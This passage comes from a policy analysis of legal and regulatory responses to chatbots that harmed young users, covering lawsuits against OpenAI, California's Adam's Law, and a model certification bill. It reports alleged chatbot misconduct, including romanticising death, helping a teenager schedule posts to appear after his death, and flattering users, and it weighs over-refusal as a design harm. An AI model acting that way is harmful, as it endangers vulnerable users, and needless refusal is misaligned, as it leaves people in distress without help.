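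Under negligence law, the Raines would also have to prove that OpenAI had been unreasonable, rather than OpenAI having to justify its design. OpenAI holds most of the evidence on either question. The Raines can demand it through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, but that takes time and expert help.

One verdict puts little pressure on a very large company unless others seem likely to follow. Meta could easily afford $6 million, but thousands of similar claims were pending, and paying that sum many times over would have been harder. In August 2026 it reached a settlement with state attorneys general. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the settlement as a landmark.

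### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

In November 2025, lawyers for other families asked California's courts to handle the ChatGPT lawsuits together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* shows that five of the eight cases in their request concerned deaths. Only two of the people who died were minors, and the oldest was 48. Allan Brooks, whose long delusional conversation Adler analysed, is one of the surviving claimants. Age checks and parental controls would not have helped most of these people, so a remedy designed around *Raine* alone would be too narrow.

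In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate the lawsuits. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together twelve cases, now known as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431), and paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported coordination, but the Raines had opposed it. Their lawsuit, the oldest of the twelve, now had to wait for the others.

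Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases. Microsoft is also a defendant. In July there were about two dozen cases, and the claimants' lawyers told him to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August he approved a team of lead lawyers for the claimants (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 cases, and the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The rulings reported so far concern how to organise the litigation, and the press reports mention no trial date.

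One of the newer cases concerns a different model from the one Adam used. Charbel Habib's son Mathias died in Lebanon in April 2026, aged 15. Habib alleges that ChatGPT drew the boy into dark philosophical discussions, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he said he was thinking of suicide. Habib counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" (the Greek philosophers' word for a flourishing life) and "flourishing" in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

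OpenAI had retrained ChatGPT six months before Mathias died, so his father's lawyers cannot simply cite that retraining as the safer design OpenAI failed to adopt. They will have to show that the retrained chatbot could have been safer still. The content of the conversations also makes the case harder, because talk about Stoic philosophy is much closer to protected expression than practical help is. Habib also alleges that the chatbot helped his son schedule social media posts to appear after his death, which helps his case more because it is practical help.

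Schulman's decisions will not bind every court. In April 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, let *Lyons v. OpenAI* continue alongside a related case in state court. Both concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The state case is about his mother's death and the federal case is about his suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). Seeborg did not rule on whether OpenAI was at fault. The two courts could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot and much of the same evidence.

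### The attorneys general

State attorneys general can act before a family sues. In their December 2025 letter, 42 of them gave AI companies until mid-January to commit to safeguards, including testing before each release. The letter creates no legal duty, but it does put the companies on notice. A company that then released an untested model would struggle to convince a jury that it had not foreseen the danger.

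On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had already sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight lawsuits share lawyers and long identical passages, but that each state filed in its own courts. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent and hurried from one model to the next with too little safety testing. Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

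Suing over misleading claims lets the states avoid many of the obstacles the Raines face. They do not need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, and it matters much less whether ChatGPT is a product. Section 230 is also a poor defence for a company's own advertising.

But a law against deception holds a company only to what it has promised, which may be less than it could achieve, and OpenAI could comply by promising less. Such lawsuits could still make testing hard to avoid for a company that wants to call its chatbot safe. Federal advertising law requires a business to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and state courts often look to federal practice. A reasonable basis for calling a chatbot "safe for teenagers" would presumably include testing it with simulated teenagers. That would be close to a testing requirement, but a company could avoid it with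 vaguer advertising, and nobody would check the tests until a state sued.

### Whether lawsuits make chatbots too cautious

Besides money, the Raines want a court order that would make ChatGPT automatically end a conversation when a user discusses self-harm or methods of suicide, always refuse questions about methods, verify users' ages, and notify parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. An independent monitor would audit OpenAI's compliance every quarter. The order is the closest the lawsuits come to creating a regulator, but it would bind only OpenAI, and the monitor would check a list of safeguards chosen in response to one death.

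Ending the conversation is the most doubtful item on the list. Miers and Yeh's warning about blunt, scripted replies applies here, since someone who has just confided in a chatbot may take its sudden silence as a rejection. The safest chatbots in Liao and colleagues' tests also referred people in danger to crisis help without ending the conversation. The Raines do have some clinical support for a more abrupt approach. In September 2025, a group of clinicians urged OpenAI to have ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately saying that it is not human and pointing the user to someone they trust or a crisis line. But that proposal still refers the user to other people, which ending the conversation alone does not do.

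Under California's risk-benefit test, the factors a jury weighs include a safer design's drawbacks for users, so it can consider the harms of over-caution. OpenAI could call clinicians to explain what happens to people when a chatbot cuts them off. But the jury will have spent weeks hearing about one boy who died, and will not meet any of the people a stricter chatbot would have turned away. Therisk that liability makes developers too cautious is a weak objection to a duty to withhold information about suicide methods, but a strong objection to damages for every long conversation that ended badly.

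### Delay and secret settlements

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit and cases that other families had brought, without disclosing the terms. Garcia had no obligation to spend years in court to establish a precedent, and a settlement can be the best outcome for a bereaved parent. But this one left the public without a jury's decision on whether Character.AI was defective or an appeal court's review of Conway's ruling, which remains one trial judge's view at an early stage of one case.

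Supporters of liability can reply that companies change their products long before a verdict. Character.AI moved to bar teenagers from open-ended chat while Garcia's lawsuit was pending. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and it announced parental controls within weeks. Bad publicity and pressure from legislators probably contributed to these changes too. The Raines dismiss the new controls as superficial. Without a judgment or a required test, a company decides for itself how much change is enough.

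A more basic problem is that lawsuits are slow. More than 15 months after the Raines sued, the case is still in its early stages, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o with several generations of newer models. A verdict could compensate the family and show every developer what a similar failure could cost, but it would provide little evidence about whether the chatbot on sale at the time of the verdict was safe.

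## California's Adam's Law on risk assessments and audits

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. From July 2027, companies that let children use their chatbots must assess the risks before each major release, and the largest must later hire outside auditors. The law requires companies to look for dangers and respond reasonably to what they find, but it does not set a score that chatbots must reach.

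### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

The state's first chatbot law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and for referring users to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report their crisis referrals to the state each year. These duties protect adults as well as children. For users they knew to be minors, operators also had to give break reminders every three hours and take steps against sexual content. SB 243 did not require any testing.

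On the same day in October 2025, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, among other things. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Newsom's stated reason, reproduced in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), was that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. This concern had merit, because even the safest chatbot in Liao and colleagues' tests did badly in one conversation out of ten, and a developer that knows its chatbot sometimes fails can foresee another failure. Read literally, AB 1064 set a standard that no test could have shown a chatbot to meet.

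In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI dropped their rival ballot measures and backed a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media (2026) called the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety* describes the alliance as a surprise, because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill the year before. Other advocates objected to OpenAI writing its own rules, and Children Now complained of "numerous loopholes". By April the sponsors had paused the campaign, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026).

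Legislators built SB 1119 and the nearly identical AB 2023 on the measure's framework. SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's press release *A Victory for Children*. In the release, Adam's parents call the law "a serious and much needed step forward".

### Who has to comply

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect that definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Adam's Law excludes customer service bots, certain video game characters, stand-alone voice assistants, and chatbots that colleges offer only for education or that employers offer only to their staff. Its duties apply to the operator, so a developer that only licenses its model to a companion app appears to have none, even if the danger comes from how it trained the model.

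Each operator must either find out how old its users are or treat everyone as a child. For apps, it can mostly rely on a signal from the phone or computer that gives the user's age bracket. Browsers may not provide this signal, so the operator must reasonably determine that a browser user is not a minor before treating them as an adult. Eichen and Leong report that the attorney general's proposed rules would accept facial age estimation or government identification, but not a user's own statement of their age or a ban on minors in the terms of service.

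An operator that excludes minors has only two duties under Adam's Law, to check ages and to publish a general description of how it does so. Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, negotiated an exemption from the law's other requirements, according to Forlini (2026) in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*.

The exemption makes sense for a law about children, and Anthropic's Claude performed best in Liao and colleagues' tests. But a companion app with a much worse record can get the same exemption by barring minors. If a 16-year-old gets past a lawful age check, the operator doesn't have to provide any of the law's special safeguards, though SB 243's crisis protocol would still apply.

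### What a risk assessment must contain

Under Adam's Law, an operator must complete an assessment before it offers Californians a new chatbot, or an update that materially changes a chatbot's functions or performance. The assessment covers four kinds of harm to children: foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe emotional harm, serious invasions of privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must summarise its evaluation results for each, describe its methods, and cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. It must then take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it identified.

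The rule on public benchmarks is sensible because published tests quickly lose their value. But the operator only has to write an explanation, and no official has to accept it before the release. The law also lets the operator decide whether to run multi-turn tests, how many conversations to simulate and whether clinicians should check the grades. A careless company could comply with the wording by running a few hundred single-turn questions and writing a paragraph of justification.

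The law's most specific testing requirement covers the safety controls rather than what the chatbot says. By January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test with representative samples of children and parents whether people can find and use these controls. Legislators could have set a similarly specific requirement for testing conversations, such as a minimum number of simulated teenagers in crisis.

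Adam's Law might not have stopped the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, but it would have given OpenAI a strong reason to run the flattery test it lacked. The update probably changed the chatbot enough to require an assessment. The law also requires reasonable measures to prevent excessive praise or flattery of children, and a company with no test for flattery would struggle to show that it had taken any. OpenAI could still have overruled its uneasy testers, because the law does not require a company to record their objections.

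Because operators assess themselves, a company that needs to reverse a bad update over a weekend does not have to wait for a regulator. It may still have to document the fix first, since the law makes no explicit exception for emergencies.

### Safeguards for children

Operators that admit children must also change the product. Unless a parent decides otherwise, a child may use the chatbot for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not send push notifications. Memory of earlier conversations is off by default, but an operator with effective controls to stop memory from weakening the safeguards can turn it on for 16- and 17-year-olds. The memory restriction does not cover information needed to keep a child safe, so OpenAI's short notes on earlier warning signs would probably be lawful.

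The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romance, claiming to have emotions, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or drug use. Some current products would have difficulty meeting these requirements, including ChatGPT for Teens, if the Youth AI Safety Institute's findings are right.

When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents, but the final text lets them offer a crisis line instead. This choice protects children for whom an alert could lead to abuse at home. It also lets a company avoid building a reliable alert system,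 the feature the institute's testers could not get to work. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep relevant records for at least three years.

### What the auditors check

Existing operators must have their first independent audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. They also need an audit before releasing a modification that their own assessment shows is riskier for children. Until 2032, operators with revenue below $500 million in the previous year need no audits, though they must still assess risks and provide the safeguards.

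The statute contains two alternative sections on audits. Which one applies depends on another bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed AB 1405 the day before he signed Adam's Law, so the section that relies on AB 1405 should apply if that bill takes effect by January 2027, as expected. According to CalMatters, the state has until 1 January 2029 to set up the registry, the day the first audits are due. A company that wants an early audit may have to choose an auditor before the registry exists.

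Auditors report on whether the company has adopted policies that comply with the law and has followed them. They must also describe its safeguards and how it tested them, which gives the company a reason to run tests. But the law guarantees auditors access to documents, not to an unreleased chatbot, and does not require them to run their own conversations, so they may never learn how the chatbot answers a suicidal 15-year-old.

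The public will see little of the audits or risk assessments. The company sends the attorney general a summary of the audit and posts a more general one on its website. The attorney general can demand the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential. The company does not have to publish the risk assessment, only a broad child safety policy. Outside researchers will therefore still lack the actual failure rate and the method behind it, which they needed from OpenAI in 2025.

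### Two releases by one company

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue plans to release a new model in August 2027. It first simulates 2,000 conversations with teenagers in crisis, and the chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 40 of them, or 2%. The company writes this in its assessment, adds a classifier and records how much the classifier helps. It then publishes its child safety policy, switches on the default limits and releases the model. No auditor has to review any of this for more than 16 months.

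The first audit is in December 2028. In June 2029 the company prepares an update that users like better, but dangerous replies rise to 80 in 2,000, or 4%. Its own assessment shows a greater risk to children, so it must have another audit before the release instead of waiting until December 2030. If the same update had been ready in mid-2028, the company could have released it without an audit, because this rule applies only after the first audit.

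The auditor may find that the company followed all its policies. The company can then release the update if its safeguards are reasonable, even if the update still fails more often than the old model. An unfavourable audit does not block the release by itself, because the law requires the company to have an audit but not to pass it. The company then has 30 business days to send its summary to the attorney general, who may not learn of the problem until children are already using the update.

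If the company had simulated only 100 conversations each time, it would have expected about two dangerous replies from the old model and four from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. It could then have reported no clear increase and avoided the extra audit. This makes a company that tests thoroughly more likely to trigger an audit than one that tests poorly. California could correct this by setting a minimum sample size, or by requiring an audit unless the company can show that the risk has not increased.

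### Penalties and lawsuits

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company negligently skipped its assessment and a court counted 100,000 Californian children as affected, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. It is unclear whether a court would count every child who used the chatbot or only those it harmed. The attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to change its conduct, which may matter more to a very large company than the fines.

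Families can sue over most of the required safeguards, including the crisis protocol and the measures against harmful replies, if an operator's failure to provide them causes a child actual harm. They can't sue under Adam's Law merely because a company skipped the risk assessment or the audit. Enforcing the testing duties therefore depends on prosecutors, who will usually see only summaries.

Adam's Law gives companies no safe harbour. A family can still sue for negligence or a design defect, and its lawyers could probably obtain the risk assessment through discovery, which makes the assessment more useful than its secrecy suggests. If a company wrote in August 2027 that its chatbot failed in 2% of simulated crises and that it had rejected a cheap fix, a jury could read that in a lawsuit over a child's death. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119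 (Padilla)* (2026) reports the industry's fear that disclosing such analyses would discourage candour and invite lawsuits. The fear is reasonable, but the law at least stops companies from protecting themselves by not assessing the risk.

### Changes between June and September

The committee's analysis describes the bill as it stood on 25 June 2026. Legislators changed it considerably before the final vote.

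| Provision | June version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year, with attention to age differences, known vulnerabilities and data from real use | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot, with no such list |
| Audit frequency | Every year | First by January 2029, then every two years and before a riskier modification |
| Audit rules | The attorney general adopts them by January 2028 | The statute sets them, alongside AB 1405 |
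| Small firms | No exemption from audits | No audits until 2032 for operators with revenue under $500 million |
| Audit reports | Full report to the attorney general, with some access for researchers | Summary to the attorney general, full report only for cause |
| Punitive damages | Prosecutors and families can seek them | The law does not list them |

The new timing of risk assessments is an improvement because all of OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o before the April 2025 rollback could have fallen between two annual assessments. Losing the list of topics is a step back, because data from real use can reveal failures that tests with simulated teenagers do not.

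Most of the other changes weakened the bill. The attorney general could have required auditors to test the chatbots themselves, and could have tightened the rules as testing improved. Now legislators would have to pass another bill to do either. Cost may have played a part, since the California Senate Committee on Appropriations had warned in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) of significant costs for writing the rules and major annual costs for reporting on audits. The loss of punitive damages matters less, because a family can still seek them in an ordinary injury claim.

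OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in the negotiations. A source told Forlini that the talks "occasionally got heightened". A year earlier, OpenAI had favoured a federal moratorium on state AI laws. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which cites Politico, Altman tried to speak to the governor in the last week of August, though a person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke directly. On 28 August, legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families can sue, and OpenAI wrote to Newsom the same day to support the bill. The timing does not prove that OpenAI obtained the change, because several other companies were asking for amendments.

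In its letter *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), OpenAI endorsed risk assessments before release and independent audits. It also defended ChatGPT's memory as a safety feature and hoped that "continued study" would improve key provisions. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) presents the bill as an extension of measures OpenAI had already adopted, such as ChatGPT for Teens, launched ten days before the letter. OpenAI's support is good evidence that a large company can afford to comply, and it also suggests that the law requires little beyond what OpenAI was already doing or planning.

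### Objections from industry and child-safety groups

In April the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill "an important step in the right direction" and preferred the Legislature to ballot measures, but opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The Chamber's industry coalition later argued that audits under European law are expensive and never-ending, and that the Legislature, not the attorney general, should define the role of audits. The coalition largely prevailed on both points. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that wanted stronger protections in other respects, had also recommended an audit every two years.

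The Chamber's coalition also considered it nearly impossible to apply a standard based on severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child", because children differ so much in age and resilience. The phrase could weaken protection for children too, since a company might argue that it need not plan for an unusually fragile teenager, the user most likely to be hurt. The most serious cases, suicide and self-harm, do not depend on the phrase because they involve physical harm.

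TechNet, another trade association, complained that California was adding rules before anyone knew whether SB 243 worked. TechNet had little evidence either way, because annual reports under SB 243 do not begin until July 2027. It also warned of two overlapping sets of duties towards minors, and legislators removed much of the overlap by repealing SB 243's provisions for known minors.

TechNet's objection to fixed time limits is harder to answer. A 17-year-old writing an essay gets the same two hours as a 13-year-old confiding in a companion chatbot, and cannot extend them without a parent's linked account. OpenAI says nearly nine in ten of its teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity in a given week. Safeguards weaken in long conversations, which is a fair argument for limiting personal chats but a weak one for cutting off homework. Legislators could have let companies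 relax the limit for study tools that their assessments showed to be safe.

The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that audits and annual assessments would cost small companies disproportionately. The revenue exemption addresses much of this concern, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Replika did far worse than ChatGPT in Liao and colleagues' tests, and small companion apps like it are the most likely to avoid an audit until 2032. An exemption based on the number of child users would have matched the risk better.

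The same group said the June bill's ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies was too vague and might violate the First Amendment. The June text defined sycophancy as validating a user's wishes mainly to increase engagement. The final law refers instead to excessive praise or flattery out of proportion to the context. A prosecutor no longer has to show why a chatbot flatters children, but the new wording may not cover a chatbot that calmly tells a teenager that everyone else is wrong. Such a reply does not obviously praise anyone, yet Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that the calm tone would not make it less persuasive.

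Adam's Law also remains open to constitutional challenge. Courts have blocked parts of an earlier California law on children's online safety, partly for vagueness. A rule about what a chatbot may say is more vulnerable to such a challenge than a duty to assess risks. If a court struck down the flattery rule, the rest of Adam's Law would survive, because the statute lets courts remove only the invalid provision.

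Several child-safety groups thought the bill was too weak, including the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, which made that argument in April. By July the institute was offering to support the bill if legislators borrowed from a New York bill based on AB 1064. A teachers' union wanted a clear ban on chatbots that simulate intimacy, affection or friendship. Legislators partly met this demand by also requiring companies to take reasonable measures to prevent simulated romance, claims of a special relationship and encouragement of emotional reliance. A chatbot may still act as a child's friend if it avoids this conduct.

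Oakland Privacy also asked legislators to protect users of every age. They did not, although most of the deaths in the families' first request to coordinate the ChatGPT cases were of adults. If a chatbot is open only to adults, California requires its operator to have a crisis protocol and to tell users that the chatbot is not human if they might think otherwise. But neither of the state's chatbot laws requires the operator to assess how the chatbot treats those users.

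## A model bill that would require certification before release

Under Adam's Law, a company can release a chatbot even after an unfavourable audit, but the Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026) would let an outside evaluator keep such a chatbot off the market. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, published the act on 24 July as a model bill for state legislatures to copy or adapt. The institute lists Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI over her son's death, among the bill's endorsers.

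No state appears to have introduced the bill by early December 2026. Most legislatures had finished their sessions when it came out, so its first real chance comes in January 2027. Legislators are certainly interested in the subject, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Its table, compiled by Gluck and Fryc (2026), includes only bills that have passed at least one chamber, so it can't rule out that a state has introduced a copy of the model bill. Congress could also displace any state version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws.

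### From written standards to a certificate

The Future of Life Institute's model bill defines a covered chatbot as any conversational AI open to the general public or to an audience likely to include minors. Unlike Adam's Law, the bill has no exception for customer service bots and no lighter rules for operators that bar minors. A bank's help bot would need a certificate, and Claude probably would too.

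A state agency would first write the standards, within 180 days of the law taking effect. It would have to consult specialists in child development, AI safety and adolescent mental health. The standards would have to address five categories of harm to minors, and the agency would review them at least once a year.

| Category | What it includes | How an evaluator could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Suicidal thoughts, eating disorders, substance use, emotional dependency, grooming | Simulated conversations |
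| Physical harm | Self-harm, violence towards others, child sexual abuse material | Simulated conversations and attempts to defeat the safeguards |
| Data practices | Collecting, keeping, sharing and training on minors' data | Inspecting the company's systems and records |
| Age-appropriate design | The interface and the features that keep users engaged | Using the product on a minor's account |
| Financial exploitation | Manipulative or deceptive selling | Reviewing offers and conversations |

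The agency would then assign the operator an evaluator from a roster of at least five. Operators would pay fees, scaled to their size, into a state fund that pays the evaluators. An auditor that a company hires has a reason to be lenient, because the company may not hire a strict one again, and this arrangement removes that reason. The bill also bars evaluators with financial ties to the operator. That could exclude some of the most experienced testers. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", counts Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its backers, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*

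The evaluator would get access to the operator's systems, data, documents and staff, whereas Adam's Law guarantees auditors only documents. The evaluator would run its own tests, separate from the company's, trying to defeat the chatbot's safeguards and simulating minors of different ages, including in long conversations. The public could read its report. The operator could release the chatbot only if the evaluator certified that it met the standards, and would need a new evaluation every year and after any substantive change.

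The agency would still have to decide how often a chatbot may fail and still be certified. Liao and colleagues' results suggest that no chatbot would pass if the agency tolerated no failures. If it accepted average performance, little would change. It could instead set the pass mark at the level of the best chatbot on the market and raise it at each yearly review, which would make certification an enforceable version of the highest feasible standard, but the bill doesn't require this. The five categories also leave out over-refusal, so a chatbot that answered every sad remark with a hotline number might pass easily.

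The bill's timetable also needs to change. Chatbots already on the market must be evaluated within three months of the law taking effect, but the agency has about six months to publish the standards. New chatbots could not launch until the standards existed. Legislators could fix this by counting the deadlines for existing and new chatbots from the day the agency publishes the standards.

The privacy rules create a less obvious problem. The bill forbids operators to train models on minors' conversations, and it defines training to include using data to "evaluate for improvement". A company therefore apparently could not study real conversations with teenagers to find out how often its chatbot fails them and correct the fault. Those conversations are the best evidence of the failure rate, which OpenAI has never published. An exception for safety measurement, with strict limits on who may read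 the data, would serve children better.

### Liability when no safer design exists

A certificate would not protect a company from lawsuits. The bill classifies chatbots as products and makes operators and developers liable for any actual injury their chatbot causes a user, adult or child. They would be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care and "no safer reasonable alternative design was available". A family in the Raines' position would no longer have to argue whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI could have built a safer one. They would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury.

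The highest feasible standard is less strict than the model bill. A company that had installed every safeguard current technology allows would meet that standard, but under the bill it would still pay for injuries caused by the remaining failures.

Supporters can defend this rule as fair, since the company earns money from the chatbot and can spread the cost of an injury across its customers, which a bereaved family cannot do. The rule also encourages safety research, because a company that pays for every injury saves money each time it finds a new way to prevent them. If it had to pay only when a safer design already existed, it would have little legal reason to invent one.

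Strict liability would make a company pay for the harm its chatbot does, though it earns nothing from most of the good. If a free chatbot talks ten people out of suicide and contributes to one death, it has probably done more good than harm, but its operator faces a lawsuit and earns nothing from helping the ten. Once the operator has installed every known safeguard, the quickest way to reduce its liability is to stop the chatbot from talking to people in distress. Legislators could keep strict liability for chatbots that give practical help with suicide, where refusing does users no harm, and require proof of a safer design in other cases.

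Liability is also less useful once a company is bankrupt, as Character.AI now is. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Disney opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million and began hiring much of the company's staff. Injured families may recover little from the old company while its technology stays in use elsewhere. Certification deals with this better because any new operator would have to put its own chatbot through an evaluation.

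The bill's penalties are much heavier than California's. Prosecutors could seek at least $7,500 for each negligent violation and at least $50,000 for one that harms a minor, though the draft lets states change these amounts. Each affected child counts separately. If a company negligently skipped an evaluation and a court counted 100,000 children as affected, the minimum penalty would be $750 million, compared with a maximum of $500 million under Adam's Law.

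### Sixty-four evaluations a year

Torney, who heads AI assessment at the Youth AI Safety Institute, describes AI products that "change from one week to the next" in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*. The model bill's list of substantive changes includes changes to model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), content policies and safety filters. An operator could argue that a small filter adjustment is not substantive, but few lawyers would advise relying on that argument because the minimum penalty applies per child.

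The table shows how the rule would affect a chatbot whose model changes every month and whose filters change every week. It assumes each evaluation takes four weeks, which is quick for a process that requires thousands of conversations and clinicians' time.

| Changes that need an evaluation | Evaluations a year | In progress at any time | If ten states adopted the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model and filter change, released separately | 64 | About 5 | 640 |
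| Every change, with each model update released alongside a filter change | 52 | 4 | 520 |
| Model updates only | 12 | About 1 | 120 |

The last column assumes that every state runs its own evaluation, because the bill has no provision for accepting another state's certificate. Twenty such chatbots in one state would need up to 1,280 evaluations a year. To complete that many, each of five evaluators would have to finish one every working day. The bill also bars an evaluator from serving the same operator for more than two consecutive "cycles", but does not define the term. If every evaluation counted as a cycle, the agency would have to change the evaluator about every two weeks.

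The operator would probably collect its changes into about 13 releases a year and submit them one after another. A fix that was ready the day after a submission would wait nearly four weeks for the next one, and four more for the result. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,200 dangerous replies a week and a better filter would reduce them to 300. An eight-week delay would allow 7,200 dangerous replies that the filter could have prevented.

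Read literally, the model bill would have made OpenAI's quick reversal of the flattering April 2025 update unlawful. The bill has no exception for emergencies, or even for returning to a version that an evaluator has already certified. The operator could take the chatbot offline, but everyone would lose access, including people who depended on it.

Legislators could let operators restore a certified version at any time. They could also allow urgent fixes to be released immediately if the operator told the agency within a day and had the fix evaluated within a few weeks. Operators would be tempted to call ordinary updates urgent, so the exemption should cover only filters and instructions, and operators should have to publish the failure they were correcting. The later evaluation matters because a hurried fix can also do harm, as when a filter that blocks every mention of self-harm blocks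 people asking for help.

A staged release would suit larger changes. The operator would give the new version to 1% of its adult users while the evaluator compared its replies with those of the old one. At ChatGPT's size in late 2025, that group would include about 12,000 people a week who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the old version answered 1% of them badly and the new one 1.5%, the evaluator would expect 180 bad replies instead of 120, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The operator of a companion app with 100,000 users would learn almost nothing this way, because a 1% group would probably include only one or two people in crisis. Staged release is therefore a useful supplement for the largest chatbots, but it can't replace simulated tests of small ones. It would also expose some adults in crisis to a version that might be worse, and would reveal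 little about how the chatbot treats children.

### What carries over from drug approval

Drug regulation is a model for certification. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) contrasts the scrutiny of drugs with the freedom given to information technology. A drug company must complete laboratory, animal and human tests before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will let it sell a drug, and the FDA can later remove an unsafe drug from the market. Brookings argues that AI companions threaten children's health and that governments should regulate them with similar tools.

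The comparison with drug regulation is strongest on the burden of proof. A drug company has to produce evidence before the public takes the risk, rather than leaving families to gather it afterwards. The comparison also holds for the power to withdraw a product, which the model bill should set out explicitly. A chatbot that failed its yearly evaluation would presumably lose its certificate, but the bill has no procedure for withdrawing a certificate between evaluations, so a state attorney general would have to ask a court for an injunction.

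The timescale of drug and device approval does not suit chatbots. Bringing a drug to market takes about nine years and a medical device about seven, according to Brookings. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with several generations of models in less than two years. A drug also remains the same substance after approval, so its trial results still apply to pills sold a decade later, but the version of a chatbot that was tested may no longer exist by the time the evaluation is published.

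Medical regulators have also had to deal with changing software. Since 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without seeking approval for each one. A state could do the same for chatbots. The operator would describe the filter adjustments it expected to make and the automated tests each would have to pass. The evaluator would approve the plan and check the records later. The chatbot in the table would then need about 12 full evaluations a year, and an urgent filter change could go out within hours.

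Drug trials also follow patients and record whether they recover or suffer side effects, while a chatbot evaluator grades replies and infers how they would affect a real teenager. That inference is reliable when a chatbot gives instructions for suicide, but much less so for emotional dependency, because researchers have little evidence about which replies cause harm over months.

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, and approves some very dangerous drugs because the diseases they treat are worse. Under the model bill, evaluators would consider only harm, so they would have no reason to prefer a chatbot that helps a lonely 16-year-old over one that refuses to discuss loneliness. A state that takes on the FDA's power to block a product should also require evaluators to weigh its benefits. The bill's liability rule is also harsher than the traditional American rule for prescription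 drugs, under which a company is generally not strictly liable for an unavoidable side effect if it made the drug properly and gave adequate warning.

### The case from innovation

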